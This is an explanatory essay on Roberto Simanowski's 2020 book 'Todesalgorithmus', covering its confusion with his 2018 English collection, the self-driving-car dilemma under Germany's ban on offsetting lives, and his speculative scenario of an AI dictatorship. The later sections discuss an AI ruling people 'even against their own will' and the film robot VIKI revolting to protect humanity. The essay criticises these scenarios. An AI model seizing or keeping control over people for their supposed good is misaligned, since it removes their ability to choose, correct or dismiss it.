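# Roberto Simanowski's "Todesalgorithmus" (2020): its arguments, its essay prize and its German reception

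## The German book and how it differs from the English one of 2018

Roberto Simanowski's *Todesalgorithmus* is a book-length philosophical essay in German about the decisions people hand over to artificial intelligence, and the ones they might hand over next. The title means "death algorithm" and the subtitle, *Das Dilemma der künstlichen Intelligenz*, means "the dilemma of artificial intelligence". Passagen Verlag in Vienna published it in spring 2020. Simanowski uses "death algorithm" to mean the rule in a self-driving car that settles in advance whom the car will hit when a fatal accident is unavoidable. He argues that any such rule breaks German law's ban on offsetting lives, which forbids weighing one human life against another, or against several. He then speculates more broadly that people who cannot stop themselves from ruining the environment might give political control to an AI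 to protect them from themselves. The essay won the Tractatus, an Austrian prize for philosophical essays, in 2020.

In 2018 Simanowski published an English book with a very similar title, *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas*. It is a collection of separate essays, and only the last concerns the death algorithm. Neither book is a translation of the other, though the similar titles have misled several people.

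### The author

Simanowski, born in 1963, grew up in East Germany and studied German literature and history in Jena. In *Not as expected*, a short first-person portrait from the University of Jena, he recalls expecting a quiet life behind the Wall as a literary critic. After the Wall fell, he went to Lisbon, San Francisco and Harvard on scholarships. He wrote his doctoral thesis on Goethe's brother-in-law and mass culture around 1800. His second thesis, which German universities traditionally expect of future professors, was about art on the internet. In 1999 he founded *dichtung-digital*, a journal for digital aesthetics in German and English, which he edited until 2014.

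Simanowski taught at Brown University from 2003, at first as an assistant professor according to Media Art History, and later held professorships in Basel and Hong Kong. Since 2018 he has lived as a freelance writer in Berlin and Rio de Janeiro. si-kommunikation's profile *Roberto Simanowski* lists *Die Zeit*, the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* and Deutschlandfunk among his outlets. He told the University of Jena that he had given up on getting a chair in Germany and wanted to write the books he really wanted to write. *Todesalgorithmus* and *Sprachmaschinen* (2025), his book on large language models, both date from these freelance years. Filk (2026), in *Die Sprachmaschine als kulturstiftendes Medium*, reviewed *Sprachmaschinen* as a work of media philosophy indebted to Heidegger.

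### The English collection

MIT Press published the 2018 collection as a small paperback of just over 200 pages in the Untimely Meditations series. Jefferson Chase translated it from German. It has an introduction, "Coming predicaments", and seven chapters. Manuel Portela, a literary scholar at the University of Coimbra, gives the fullest account of them in *Ethicizing algorithms* (2019).

The first chapter criticises "Building Global Community", the manifesto that Mark Zuckerberg published on Facebook in February 2017. In Portela's summary, the chapter argues that Zuckerberg's talk of civic engagement distracts from the company's drive to control and sell its users' attention, and that the platform's design makes public conversation poorer. The second chapter is about "smombies", people who walk around absorbed in their phones. Librarians have catalogued the third chapter under two titles,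 "Marshmallow culture" and "New media: Pandora's gift"; it probably deals with the culture of instant gratification, which Portela lists among the book's subjects. The fourth contrasts two kinds of media education. In the "traffic cop" model pupils learn how to operate the tools, while in the detective model they investigate how the tools affect democracy, privacy and other rights. The fifth chapter is about digital artworks that turn text into something no longer meant for reading. The sixth is about Uber and draws on Simanowski's encounters with drivers in Rio de Janeiro and Hong Kong.

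Portela covers the seventh chapter, which gave the collection its title, in a single sentence. He reads the death algorithm as a symptom of a utilitarian habit of social engineering, which calculates the value of human lives and so contradicts established legal and ethical principles. The 2018 book therefore already contained, at least in outline, the objection with which the German book begins.

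Simanowski's remedy in 2018 was fairly conventional. In a passage that Portela quotes from the introduction, he calls for the "ethicization of technology", in which the public works out its values in the domain of culture and legal regulation then secures them. In the 2020 book he turns from how humans should make rules for machines to whether machines might do better at making rules for humans. This change separates the two books more than length or language does.

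The other review, John Gilbey's *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas, by Roberto Simanowski* (2019), appeared in *Times Higher Education*. Gilbey teaches in a computer science department and writes science fiction. He calls the death algorithm central to the book's message. That is generous, since only one of the seven chapters is about it, and Gilbey himself notes that the chapters could largely stand alone. He asks whether a buyer would want a car whose makers had given an unknown pedestrian a better chance of survival than the buyer's own family. The style, "aggressive and untamed" in Chase's translation, won him over, and he compares it to Kurt Vonnegut's. Portela likes the book too, but notes that its tone is often polemical and some of its evidence is anecdotal.

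### How the two books get confused

Portela cites a "German edition, 2017" of the English collection, but no such edition seems to exist. The collection's library record lists no German book as the source and has the heading "Essays. Selections", which is standard for a selection of an author's pieces. Chase must have worked from German texts, but apparently not from a published German volume.

The most likely explanation for the date is a mix-up with a sister volume. Simanowski published *Abfall. Das alternative ABC der neuen Medien* with Matthes & Seitz in Berlin in 2017, and MIT Press issued the English translation, *Waste*, in 2018, the same year as the death algorithm collection. The library record for *Waste* does name the German original. Portela lists the German dates of several of Simanowski's books and may have attached this one to the wrong title, though this is an inference based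 on the dates.

The prize has caused a second confusion. Simanowski's *How We Are Saving the World with Digital Technology* (2021), an essay in the Austrian art magazine *springerin* on AI as a benevolent dictator, ends with a note on the author. The note lists *The Death Algorithm and Other Digital Dilemmas* as the winner of the 2020 Tractatus prize and describes it as a speculative picture of the reign of AI. The prize and the description fit the German book, but the title is that of the English one. Perhaps a translator looked for an existing English title and took the nearest. The Cologne philosophy festival phil.cologne avoids the error in its profile *Roberto Simanowski* by translating the German title literally, as "Death Algorithm: The Artificial Intelligence Dilemma". A reader who searches for an English book of that name will find the 2018 collection instead.

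Only the German book won the Tractatus, but the English collection has a distinction of its own, which makes the two easier to confuse. Temporal Communities' profile *Roberto Simanowski*, from a research cluster at the Freie Universität Berlin, lists the collection among the American review journal *CHOICE*'s Outstanding Academic Titles for 2019.

The words "Deutsche Erstausgabe" (first German edition) in the imprint of *Todesalgorithmus* do not imply that the book is a translation, although German publishers often use this label for translations. The imprint lists no translator or earlier title, and Passagen used the same label for Simanowski's next book, *Das Virus und das Digitale* (2021), which he also wrote in German.

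### What the German book contains

"Todesalgorithmus" probably has three parts containing 21 short sections in all, along with a preface, an afterword, endnotes and an editorial note. The division into parts is unconfirmed, since the contents list does not distinguish part titles from section titles. In the text, however, "Würde des Menschen" appears above the first section as a part title, and two later entries in the contents list, "Herrschaft der Maschinen" and "List der Vernunft", look like the titles of the other two. Simanowski also names three subjects in the same order in the first sentence of the preface, which supports this reading: the death algorithm, the climate crisis, and humanity's return to a paradise without free will.

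| Part | Sections, in English | Counterpart in the 2018 collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Würde des Menschen (human dignity) | SpamAssassin; Terminator 7; Offsetting the value of lives; The switchman after 9/11; Moral Machine; Rules for killing; Unconstitutionality; The logic of sacrifice; Technical culture; Orders of things | Chapter 7 |
| Herrschaft der Maschinen (rule of the machines) | HAL's grandchildren; Anthrobscene; AI dictatorship; Asimov's fourth law; Posthumanism | None known |
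| List der Vernunft (the cunning of reason) | Hegel in Silicon Valley; Free will; Managing directors of the world spirit; Digital pantheism; Spirit and technology; Social engineers | None known |

The first part covers the same subject as the seventh chapter of the English book. Its title echoes the first article of the German constitution, which declares human dignity inviolable. Simanowski returned to this theme in a 2021 book chapter on dignity as a victim of AI, which he lists in *Bücher / Aufsätze*.

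The other two parts appear to be new. "Anthrobscene" is a pun on "Anthropocene", the proposed name for an age in which humans shape the planet, and it refers to the ecological crisis that gives people a motive to accept an AI dictatorship. "The cunning of reason" comes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who thought that reason works itself out in history, often without the knowledge of the people who advance it. Hegel called this reason the world spirit, and Simanowski casts the inventors of Silicon Valley as its managing directors. No chapter title in the 2018 collection touches on the climate or Hegel, and neither Portela nor Gilbey mentions them. Simanowski may have raised either in passing in 2018, but probably not at this length.

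How much of the older chapter went into the new book is unconfirmed. The new book has an editorial note at the back, where German publishers usually record earlier printings, so there is reason to suspect some reuse. The two books also share an example. In MIT Press's description of the 2018 collection, the car must choose between a group of pedestrians, a mother and child, and a brick wall. On the second page of the German text, the choice is between a group of pedestrians, a child, and the wall of a building. This overlap is too small to show that Simanowski carried over whole passages.

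### A speculative essay

In the preface, Simanowski says he takes his method from speculative design, in which designers ask "what if?", imagine a future, and invent products for it to start a public argument about what people would accept. He asks the same question but doesn't invent products. His purpose also differs, since he says he wants only to draw attention to the limits of acceptance and how they shift, not to shift them himself. This explanation of the book affects how far a critic can hold him to his claims.

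This matters most for the AI dictatorship, which a hasty reader could mistake for a proposal. Simanowski concedes that neither technology nor politics is ready for it. He writes that whether such a paradise would be desirable depends on what one takes the meaning of life to be and on how much autonomy, nudging and social scoring one wants. Still, it is hard to observe the limit of what is thinkable without moving it. Simanowski spends a third of the book making an unthinkable arrangement thinkable, and he has probably moved that limit a little for some readers, whatever he intended.

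Simanowski places his scenario between two familiar ones. In dystopian science fiction, AI dominates or destroys humanity. Technology enthusiasts imagine humans keeping intelligent machines as slaves or becoming machines themselves. In his version, AI seizes power, but only to save people from ruining themselves.

For the book's form, Simanowski goes back to the classical essay as Theodor W. Adorno described it. He quotes Adorno as saying that the essay freely connects in thought whatever comes together in its chosen subject. He also borrows the phrase "vagabond thinking" from a more recent philosopher, for thinking that is meant more to stimulate than to be consistent, and more to be heard than to be right.

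Simanowski opens the book with SpamAssassin, a program that filters junk mail, and calls the death algorithm its younger brother because both decide what may survive. The comparison is a striking introduction, and it prepares the reader for software that learns to decide under supervision and later without it. He then claims that every current and future fantasy about intelligent machines descends from the self-learning junk mail filter. This is historically wrong, since researchers were training machines to recognise patterns in the 1950s and SpamAssassin dates from 2001.

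Simanowski builds the book around a comparison, calling the death algorithm the test drive for a society in which AI takes the wheel. In both cases, people hand control to software. But on his own account, the problem with the self-driving car is that humans must fix its choice beforehand, whereas under an AI dictatorship they would have stopped choosing. An essayist in Adorno's sense may put the two cases side by side without proving that one leads to the other. Readers who want an argument that it does will have to look for it in the later parts.

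Simanowski makes some claims without the "what if", however. He states as fact that self-driving cars are coming, that they will sharply cut travel costs, energy use and accidents, and that it would be morally irresponsible not to introduce them. He treats it as equally certain that there will still be some accidents in which deaths are unavoidable and the only choice is who dies. These are claims about the world that can be checked against evidence, and the dilemma of the first part depends on the last of them.

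## Programming a fatal accident and human dignity

Simanowski sets out the argument of the first part in the preface and in the section on SpamAssassin. It has four premises:

1. Self-driving cars will cut accidents, so it would be wrong not to introduce them.
2. Some accidents will still leave only a choice of who dies.
3. A human driver reacts to such an accident on the spot, but a programmer has to settle the car's reaction beforehand.
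4. Whatever the programmer settles on, it sets one life against another, and German law forbids this.

If all four are true, people have a moral duty to introduce a machine that nobody can lawfully program.

Simanowski supports the first premise with familiar points about computers. The car's computer draws on the driving experience of all the others, processes more information than a person, and faster, and never gets tired, drives drunk or texts at the wheel. Tafani, writing at the time, was not convinced. In *Dilemmata der Maschinen*, she traces the promise of the accident-free car back to a Chevrolet film of 1935 and warns that machine errors may replace human ones. One of her examples is a car that mistook a white lorry for sky and crashed into it. Driverless taxis have since become an everyday service in several cities, and the crash figures so far support Simanowski's premise.

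### The ban on offsetting lives

Lawyers derive the ban on offsetting lives against each other (Aufrechnungsverbot) from two articles of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution: Article 1, which guarantees human dignity, and Article 2, which guarantees the right to life. The Basic Law does not state the ban explicitly. The leading case is about hijacked airliners.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act that allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people. The Federal Constitutional Court (2006) struck this power down. It held that the power violated the right to life, read together with the guarantee of dignity, as far as it affected people on board who had no part in the crime. The court also held that the federation had no authority to make such a law, which is the first reason given in its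 press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

The court's reasoning about dignity is the part relevant to cars. In *Tod durch Algorithmus*, the Trier law professor von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) quotes the central passage, which says that a state that kills the passengers to save others turns them into things and strips them of their rights. The court would allow the state to act against an aircraft with only terrorists on board, because they are responsible for what they have set in motion. The killing can therefore be justified by the responsibility of those killed, but not by the number of people saved.

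Simanowski's section title "The switchman after 9/11" links this ruling to an older problem. In 1951 the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel imagined a runaway goods wagon heading for a crowded passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel argued that the official had done wrong but that the law should excuse him. He had in mind doctors who had been tried for taking part in the Nazi killing of patients and who said they had selected some in order to save many more. Most German criminal lawyers now seem to reject the excuse when the victims, like the workers, were not already in danger.

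German lawyers have never agreed about the 2006 ruling. Critics object that the court protects the dignity of the passengers absolutely and forgets the people on the ground. The ruling also concerns killing by the state, whereas private companies write the software for cars. Von Ungern-Sternberg partly addresses this difference by arguing that the guarantee of dignity also applies to private companies, so they may not program a car to prefer some kinds of people to others.

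### What the ethics commission forbade and allowed

In 2016 the federal transport minister appointed a 14-member commission, chaired by former Constitutional Court judge Udo Di Fabio, to draw up ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. Its members included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The report of the Ethik-Kommission Automatisiertes und Vernetztes Fahren (2017) supports Simanowski's first premise only in a weaker form, that introducing automated cars *can* be a moral duty if it makes use of a real chance to reduce harm.

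The commission is closer to him on the third premise. Its example is a car on a hillside road with several children playing ahead. A human driver would have to decide whether to go over the cliff and die or carry on into the children. In a fully automated car, a programmer has already made that decision in general terms, without seeing the road. A court can decide afterwards that what a desperate driver did was unlawful but excusable. The commission doubts that anyone can turn such a judgement into a rule beforehand, and concludes that nobody can program a choice between lives that is beyond ethical doubt.

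It still set limits. Cars must protect people before animals and property. When an accident is unavoidable, the software may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbade offsetting victims against one another, and those who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who have no part in them. Between these last two prohibitions, it stated that general programming to reduce the number of people injured "can be defensible", which seems to conflict with them.

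The explanation later in the report also covers deaths. Programming cars to minimise the number of people injured or killed could be compatible with human dignity if it reduces every road user's risk equally. The commission refuses to conclude from this that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it classes every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong. It also admits that its members did not finish discussing one case, in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how to save as many as possible. This case is very close to the one that interests Simanowski.

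Parliament settled part of the matter in 2021, a year after the book came out. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers someone's life, it may not weight people by personal characteristics. Programming a car to favour children is therefore illegal in Germany, but the section does not mention the number of victims, so it is unclear whether a car may favour the larger group. As of late 2026, it is unconfirmed whether parliament has changed this wording.

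### The Moral Machine

The German rule on age conflicts with the preference most people expressed in the largest survey on the question. The Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the survey, called Moral Machine, as an online game. Players saw two possible outcomes of a crash and picked one. The scenarios varied nine factors, including whether the victims were people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, young or old, and whether they were crossing the road legally. According to Tafani, the platform collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Respondents clearly preferred to spare children over old people. They also slightly preferred to spare women over men, business people over the homeless, and athletic people over overweight ones.

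Accounts differ on how the researchers wanted to use these results. Von Ungern-Sternberg writes that they concluded cars should follow the preference for children. According to Tafani, they conceded that policymakers need not adopt this preference but should be ready to justify going against it, given how strong it is.

Simanowski devotes a section of the book to the Moral Machine survey, and a later essay suggests what he would object to in it. In *Narrative der Weltbeglückung* (2023), written for the monthly *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik*, he discusses how OpenAI uses users' ratings to adjust its language models. Users rate answers without giving reasons, as if voting, so the majority wins and the better argument may lose. He calls this the mathematisation of ethics as well as of morals. If morals are the values people hold and ethics is the reasoning they use to examine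 them, his complaint is that counting has replaced reasoning. This applies to the Moral Machine at least as well as to chatbots, since its players chose who should die without ever having to defend their choices.

### A child and two pensioners

In the preface, Simanowski asks whether the car should avoid the child or the pensioners. Suppose that two pensioners are crossing the car's lane and a child is crossing the lane beside it. The car cannot stop in time, and whoever it hits will die. Four simple rules give these results:

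| Rule | Who dies | Who dies if they swap lanes | What the software must know about the people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewest deaths | The child | The child | How many there are |
| Spare the young | The pensioners | The pensioners | Their ages |
| Chance | Either, with equal probability | Either, with equal probability | Nothing |
| Always brake in lane | The pensioners | The child | Nothing |

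Sparing the young clearly breaks the ban, because it treats one child's life as worth more than the lives of two old people. Von Ungern-Sternberg compares this with voting, where an 18-year-old and an 88-year-old each have one vote even though the 18-year-old will live with the decisions for much longer. Minimizing deaths also involves weighing lives, by number, which on the face of it is what the court refused to do with the airliner.

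The other two rules are harder to fit into Simanowski's claim. A programmer who leaves the choice to chance has not compared one person with another. Von Ungern-Sternberg accepts drawing lots as a way to spread a risk equally, and mentions the US draft lottery for the Vietnam War. But half the time the car will leave its lane and kill a child it would otherwise have missed. This is a kind of sacrifice, because someone who was in no danger dies to save two people who were.

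Braking without leaving the lane also avoids this. The car behaves like a train on rails, and people off the road know they are safe from it. The drawback grows with the number of people in the car's path, since the car would hit ten pensioners while braking rather than swerve towards one child.

Simanowski could reply that braking in lane is a choice too. In the 2023 essay he writes that we do not know which values to give the AI in a car but cannot avoid giving it some. Von Ungern-Sternberg likewise says that letting things take their course is a decision that disadvantages somebody. But people can decide who bears a risk without ranking lives. A town that builds a pedestrian crossing on one street and not on the next has made such a decision, and nobody accuses it of valuing some residents above others. The preface's claim that every choice breaks the ban is therefore wrong. Choosing by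 age breaks it and choosing by number probably does, but always braking in lane does not. The premise holds only in a narrower form. A programmer who wants the car to do better than brake must have it either compare the people in front of it or pick among them blindly.

In the book's opening example, the car could also hit the wall of a building, which would put its passengers at risk. Von Ungern-Sternberg cites surveys in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for others, but would rather buy one that protects its passengers. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to favour the passengers. She thinks the law should not let them do so when lives are at stake on both sides. A driver who saves himself in a panic may deserve to be excused, but a passenger in a self-driving car has made no decision to excuse. The commission is less strict. It would not oblige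 car users to give up their lives for others, though it also forbids them to sacrifice people who have no part in the traffic.

### Would a car ever have to choose?

Matzner (2019), in *Autonome Trolleys und andere Probleme*, disputes the second premise. The dilemma presupposes a car that recognises an unavoidable accident in time and can still control its own movements, a combination he thinks is unlikely. Cars that react faster than people will avoid many of these accidents, and simulations based on real crashes suggest that quicker emergency braking could prevent up to half of them. In the rest, the car may already be braking as hard as it can when it becomes clear that braking will fail, which leaves little chance of steering precisely without skidding. A manufacturer who wanted the car to drive into a wall on purpose would have to train special models on expensive data, and those models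 would themselves be dangerous if they switched on by mistake.

Matzner also objects that the dilemma leaves out uncertainty. The philosopher Philippa Foot deliberately made the outcomes certain when she introduced the runaway tram in 1967, but a car has only sensor readings and statistical estimates. Von Ungern-Sternberg makes the same point with a hypothetical case in which a car that swerves has an 85 percent chance of injuring a pedestrian on the pavement and a 55 percent chance of killing them.

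Software that relies on estimates still weighs lives against each other, though, even when nobody's death is certain. Suppose that each of the two pensioners has a 30 percent chance of dying if the car stays in its lane, and the child has a 55 percent chance if the car swerves. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 in the first case and 0.55 in the second, so a car programmed to minimise expected deaths will swerve towards the child. It would make the same kind of comparison in many dangerous situations that end without a death. Some comparisons are also harder than counting deaths. Von Ungern-Sternberg asks whether a 50 percent risk of serious injury, such as brain damage, is worse than a 10 percent risk of death.

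Uncertainty also makes age relevant again, because old people are more likely to die from the same impact. She cites a crash study in which a 70-year-old driver was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. Software has to take age into account to avoid underestimating the danger to pensioners, but it will then steer towards younger people more often, for reasons unrelated to the worth of their lives. She considers this justified as a statistical prediction of harm. Her view is difficult to reconcile with the commission's strict wording on age, and the 2021 law does not clearly settle the point.

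Matzner is probably right that clear-cut dilemmas will be rare, and Simanowski should not have treated them as certain. But Simanowski's legal argument does not depend on them, because a car that compares risks to different people raises the same question.

### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

The ethics commission raises a more serious objection to the fourth premise. The passengers on a hijacked aircraft are particular people, whereas nobody knows who the victims of a crash will be when a programmer writes the rule for it. If the rule lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was also in the interest of the later victims until the accident happened. The commission compares such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which makes everyone safer even though it harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

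Three people know that two of them will be in one lane and one in the other, but not who will be where or which lane the car will be in. If the car always brakes without leaving its lane, each has a one in two chance of dying. If it minimises deaths, the chance falls to one in three, so all three have reason to prefer the second rule, including the one it will kill. Von Ungern-Sternberg accepts this argument. She adds that being in the larger or smaller group is a matter of luck, so the rule does not put any class of people at a permanent disadvantage. She also points out that doctors in a disaster already try to save as many people as they can.

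The calculation depends on all three people being in the same position, but in real traffic they seldom are. A car that always brakes in its lane does not endanger someone walking alone on the pavement, but a car that may swerve to save a group does. The rule may still save lives overall, but it does not meet the commission's own condition that it reduce everyone's risk to the same degree.

The distinction between known and unknown victims is also weaker than it looks. The Aviation Security Act was a general rule too, and parliament passed it before anyone knew who would be on the aircraft. A citizen might well have thought that the power to shoot would lower her own risk of dying in an attack, since she was as likely to be on the ground as in the air. The court still struck it down because of what the state would do to the passengers when it used the power. The situation is similar when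 a car's sensors have detected a particular child and the car swerves into her to save a larger group. Von Ungern-Sternberg replies that the Act curtailed the right to life directly, whereas crash software distributes the risks of driving to protect as many lives as possible. This reply is persuasive when the child has a fair chance of survival, but less so when her death is practically certain.

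Simanowski returned to the legal question in his 2021 chapter on dignity's "resistance to weighing", published in *Transformative Technologien*. The book's editors, Fateh-Moghadam and Zech (2021), say the chapter is about how AI decisions over life and death affect a principle most people have accepted until now. Its section headings include the switchman's dilemma, the ban on using people as instruments, and "Normierung durch Technik", the setting of norms by technology. The ethics commission's report gives some support to the worry that technology will set norms. In 2006 the court would not let the state kill a planeload of passengers to save people on the ground. In 2017 the commission, chaired by a former judge of that court, adopted wording that might allow software to minimise the number of dead.

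## Letting an AI govern to save humans from themselves

In the first part of *Todesalgorithmus*, people let software drive for a few seconds because they have no choice. In the other two parts, Simanowski imagines them willingly giving it control over how they live. He calls the result an AI dictatorship (KI-Diktatur). He outlines the argument in the book's preface and restates it in his 2021 essay for *springerin*, which is the fullest freely available version.

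### From the climate crisis to a benevolent dictator

In the preface, Simanowski traces the climate crisis to earlier technical successes such as the combustion engine, fossil-fuelled industry and air travel, just as the dilemma of the self-driving car arises from the success of AI research. Some people hope to end the crisis with smarter technology and a carbon tax at the border. Others think that people will have to live differently, in a society that has given up on growth. Simanowski leans towards the second view, but he sees an obstacle in modern people's preference for themselves over others and for the present over the future, a weakness that the defects of democracy double. Humans therefore seem unable to secure their own survival. A strong AI might manage it if they appointed it to rule over them as a worried nanny or a benevolent dictator.

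Simanowski explains how democracy doubles the weakness in the essay, not the preface, using an argument from the Vienna sociologist Ingolfur Blühdorn. Capitalism sets capital against labour, and democracies keep the peace between them by creating wealth, which uses up natural resources. On this view, a democracy can't simply decide to give up economic growth, because it needs growth to keep that peace. A simpler explanation would be that politicians need the votes of people who have the weakness.

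Simanowski wrote the essay before the German election of 2021, when the Greens hoped to lead the next government and an employers' think tank was campaigning against their "bans". He recalls that pupils who skipped school for the Fridays for Future protests were often told to study hard, become engineers and save the climate with green technology. He wonders what would happen if the engineers went further than anyone intended and built a strong AI that gets people to change their habits, instead of a weak one that reduces energy use.

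### A failure of will

The British scientist James Lovelock had already suggested that AI might rescue the planet. He developed Gaia theory, in which the Earth is "a single, complex, self-regulating system" (The Economist, *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*). In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted that hyperintelligent machines, which he called cyborgs, would replace humans as the leading species. They would cooperate with humans because they too could not live in temperatures above 50 degrees Celsius.

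Simanowski objects that Lovelock never explains why the cyborgs would need humans to stop the warming, since humans are a main cause of it. He also thinks the crisis is mainly a problem of will, whereas Lovelock treats it as a problem of knowledge and so assumes that a cleverer species would be an ally. People know that their way of life is the problem but can't bring themselves to change it. Psychologists call this present bias, the habit of giving the here and now too much weight, and it makes both New Year's resolutions and climate summits fail. A cigarette today feels more important than health in 20 years, and the local economy feels more important than the future of the global environment.

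The AI's main task would be to hold people to the resolutions they have already made. Simanowski writes that in a fully networked world it would track the carbon footprint of every factory and product, and who had used up their allowance of air miles and beef. It would put ecology before economics everywhere, without exception.

Simanowski compares voting for this kind of government to setting an alarm clock, because people agree today to something that will hurt tomorrow but will still be right. If enough people know that they should change and that they are too weak to do it, they might support a party that restricts them. Later they might move the power to set limits from regional politics to a global AI. He points to the European Union as a precedent, since its member states already leave many economic, legal and ecological rules to a higher body.

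Simanowski is right that knowing more about the climate has not been enough, but weakness of will is only part of the reason. Engineers cut the cost of solar power by more than four fifths in the 2010s, and people need much less willpower to choose clean electricity when it is cheap. The comparison with smoking is also imperfect, because a smoker harms herself later, whereas someone who flies on holiday mostly harms other people. Staying at home would also make no measurable difference unless millions did the same. An alarm clock helps people keep a resolution they have already made, but someone who still flies may never have made one, either because she is selfish or because she is waiting for others to start.

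The diagnosis also weakens the case for a strong AI. If people already know what to do, they mainly need something to keep records and enforce limits, and a database and a police force could ration air miles and beef. Greater intelligence would help find new solutions, which is why Lovelock wanted it, or help make the regime impossible to evade or overthrow. Simanowski wrote in 2020 that the technology was not ready for his scenario. As of late 2026, no AI governs a country, though AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

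### Jonas, China and a new story

Simanowski calls the democratic installation of an AI dictator a political squaring of the circle. He cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who suspected in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that a dictatorship was more likely to bring about an ecological turn because it could impose unpopular measures without worrying about voters. Jonas was thinking of the socialist states, but their record does not support him. A government that doesn't have to worry about voters can also ignore the people harmed by its pollution. East Germany burned so much lignite that its sulphur dioxide emissions per head were among the highest in Europe. Simanowski comes from Cottbus, in the middle of the lignite fields, but does not mention this in the essay.

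Simanowski considers China as a model and rejects it. The Chinese state wins acceptance of its limits on freedom by promising more consumption, so it can hardly present consuming less as a gain. He thinks people will accept restraint only as part of a story that gives them something in return. He proposes a secular successor to religion, in which the answer to "What do I live for?" is future generations.

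This makes the AI look less necessary. People won't elect an AI dictator unless the story convinces them, and if it does, they may not need one. Simanowski's best reply is again the alarm clock analogy, since people who mean to get up still oversleep.

### Asimov's later law

In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), the central computer VIKI leads the robots in a revolt for the humans' own good. VIKI tells the humans that they are poisoning their environment and keep inventing new ways to destroy themselves, and that the robots have to save them, as if they were children.

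VIKI appeals to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which are ranked by priority. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless this conflicts with the first two laws. Simanowski points out that VIKI is following a further law, the "Zeroth Law", which Asimov added in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985) and placed above the other three. It repeats the first law with "humanity" in place of "a human being". A robot that must protect humanity as a whole may have to harm individuals who endanger it, so in Simanowski's reading the law allows VIKI to kill.

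This conflicts with the first part of the book, because a ruler that may kill some people to save humanity breaks the ban on offsetting lives. In a smaller case of the same kind, the film's hero hates robots because one of them calculated the odds of survival and saved him from drowning instead of a little girl. An ecological dictator could ration beef without killing anyone or violating the right to life, but if its highest law is the survival of humanity, it has no reason in principle to stop at rationing when people resist. Asimov saw another difficulty. In *Robots and Empire*, the robot that acts on the Zeroth Law breaks down because it cannot be certain that its action was good for humanity.

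### Paradise and the world spirit

Simanowski gives the transfer of power a theological meaning. In the Bible, humans lose paradise after reaching for the knowledge of good and evil. If they leave their affairs to a machine, they return to the state before that knowledge, where they no longer have to decide or risk deciding wrongly. They already hand over a few decisions when an app plans their route or an algorithm finds them a partner.

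The image of Adam and Eve fits the navigation app better than the AI dictatorship. A driver who always follows the app may forget how to find the way, but the citizens in the essay know what is right and lack the strength to do it. They would still know it if an AI forced them to give up steak.

In the Hegelian frame, such a machine could come about without anyone planning it. Hegel's examples of people who unknowingly serve the world spirit were conquerors such as Caesar and Napoleon, whom he called "Geschäftsführer des Weltgeistes". Translators usually render this as "agents of the world spirit", but in modern German a Geschäftsführer is a company's managing director, so the phrase also fits Silicon Valley. Its inventors want to sell products, but they may end up building the machine that relieves humans of their freedom.

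Hegel's philosophy is an awkward fit for this idea. He saw world history as progress in the consciousness of freedom, and an AI dictatorship would end that progress for humans. He also did not want to return to paradise, which he described as a park where only animals could stay. The thesis works better if spirit passes from humans to machines, much as humans help bring about the next species in Lovelock's account. Simanowski may mean something like this, since two later sections are titled "Digital pantheism" and "Spirit and technology".

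The idea of the world spirit returns in *Sprachmaschinen*, where Filk finds a more serious problem with it. He asks what the point of criticising technology is if it realises itself through people and its course is inevitable. The same question applies to the vote in the 2020 scenario, because choosing an AI ruler means little if the outcome is already inevitable.

### Could people agree to it?

The alarm clock analogy is the strongest part of Simanowski's case, but an alarm clock, unlike a dictator, is set by the person who has to get up, and she can turn it off in the morning. A majority that appointed an AI would also bind everyone else, including people not yet born. Democracies bind minorities too, but the losers can hope to win the next election.

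The proposal therefore depends on whether voters can dismiss the AI. If they can, they will probably do so the first time its policies cause them hardship, since the argument assumes that they are weak-willed. Otherwise, they consent once and the AI then rules them regardless of what they want. Simanowski asks whether people could have their resolutions enforced "potentially even against their own will", but he gives no rule for how long a resolution should bind. The EU is not a precedent for a permanent transfer of power, because its member states' governments help to make its laws and a member can leave, as Britain did in January 2020, shortly before his book came out. In Germany, a permanent AI dictatorship would also be unconstitutional, since Article 79 of the Basic Law forbids any amendment that touches the principles of human dignity or democracy.

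Simanowski cites Kant in support of his argument, but Kant better supports the opposing one. In his essay on enlightenment (1784), Kant writes that people may postpone enlightenment for themselves but may not renounce it, least of all for later generations. Simanowski quotes this sentence and interprets "enlightenment" as "saving the climate". In the original, Kant is arguing that a church assembly may not bind its successors to a fixed creed and keep them under permanent guardianship. He says no age may do this to the next. Earlier in the essay, he mocks people who let a doctor decide their diet.

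A democracy can give the future some protection from a present majority without appointing a ruler it can't remove. In March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's climate law left too much of the emissions cuts until after 2030 and so endangered the future freedom of the young people who had brought the complaint. Parliament tightened the targets within months. Simanowski could fairly reply that a target is only another resolution that may not be kept, but the ruling still gave the future some protection.

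### Who would instruct it, and would it be kind?

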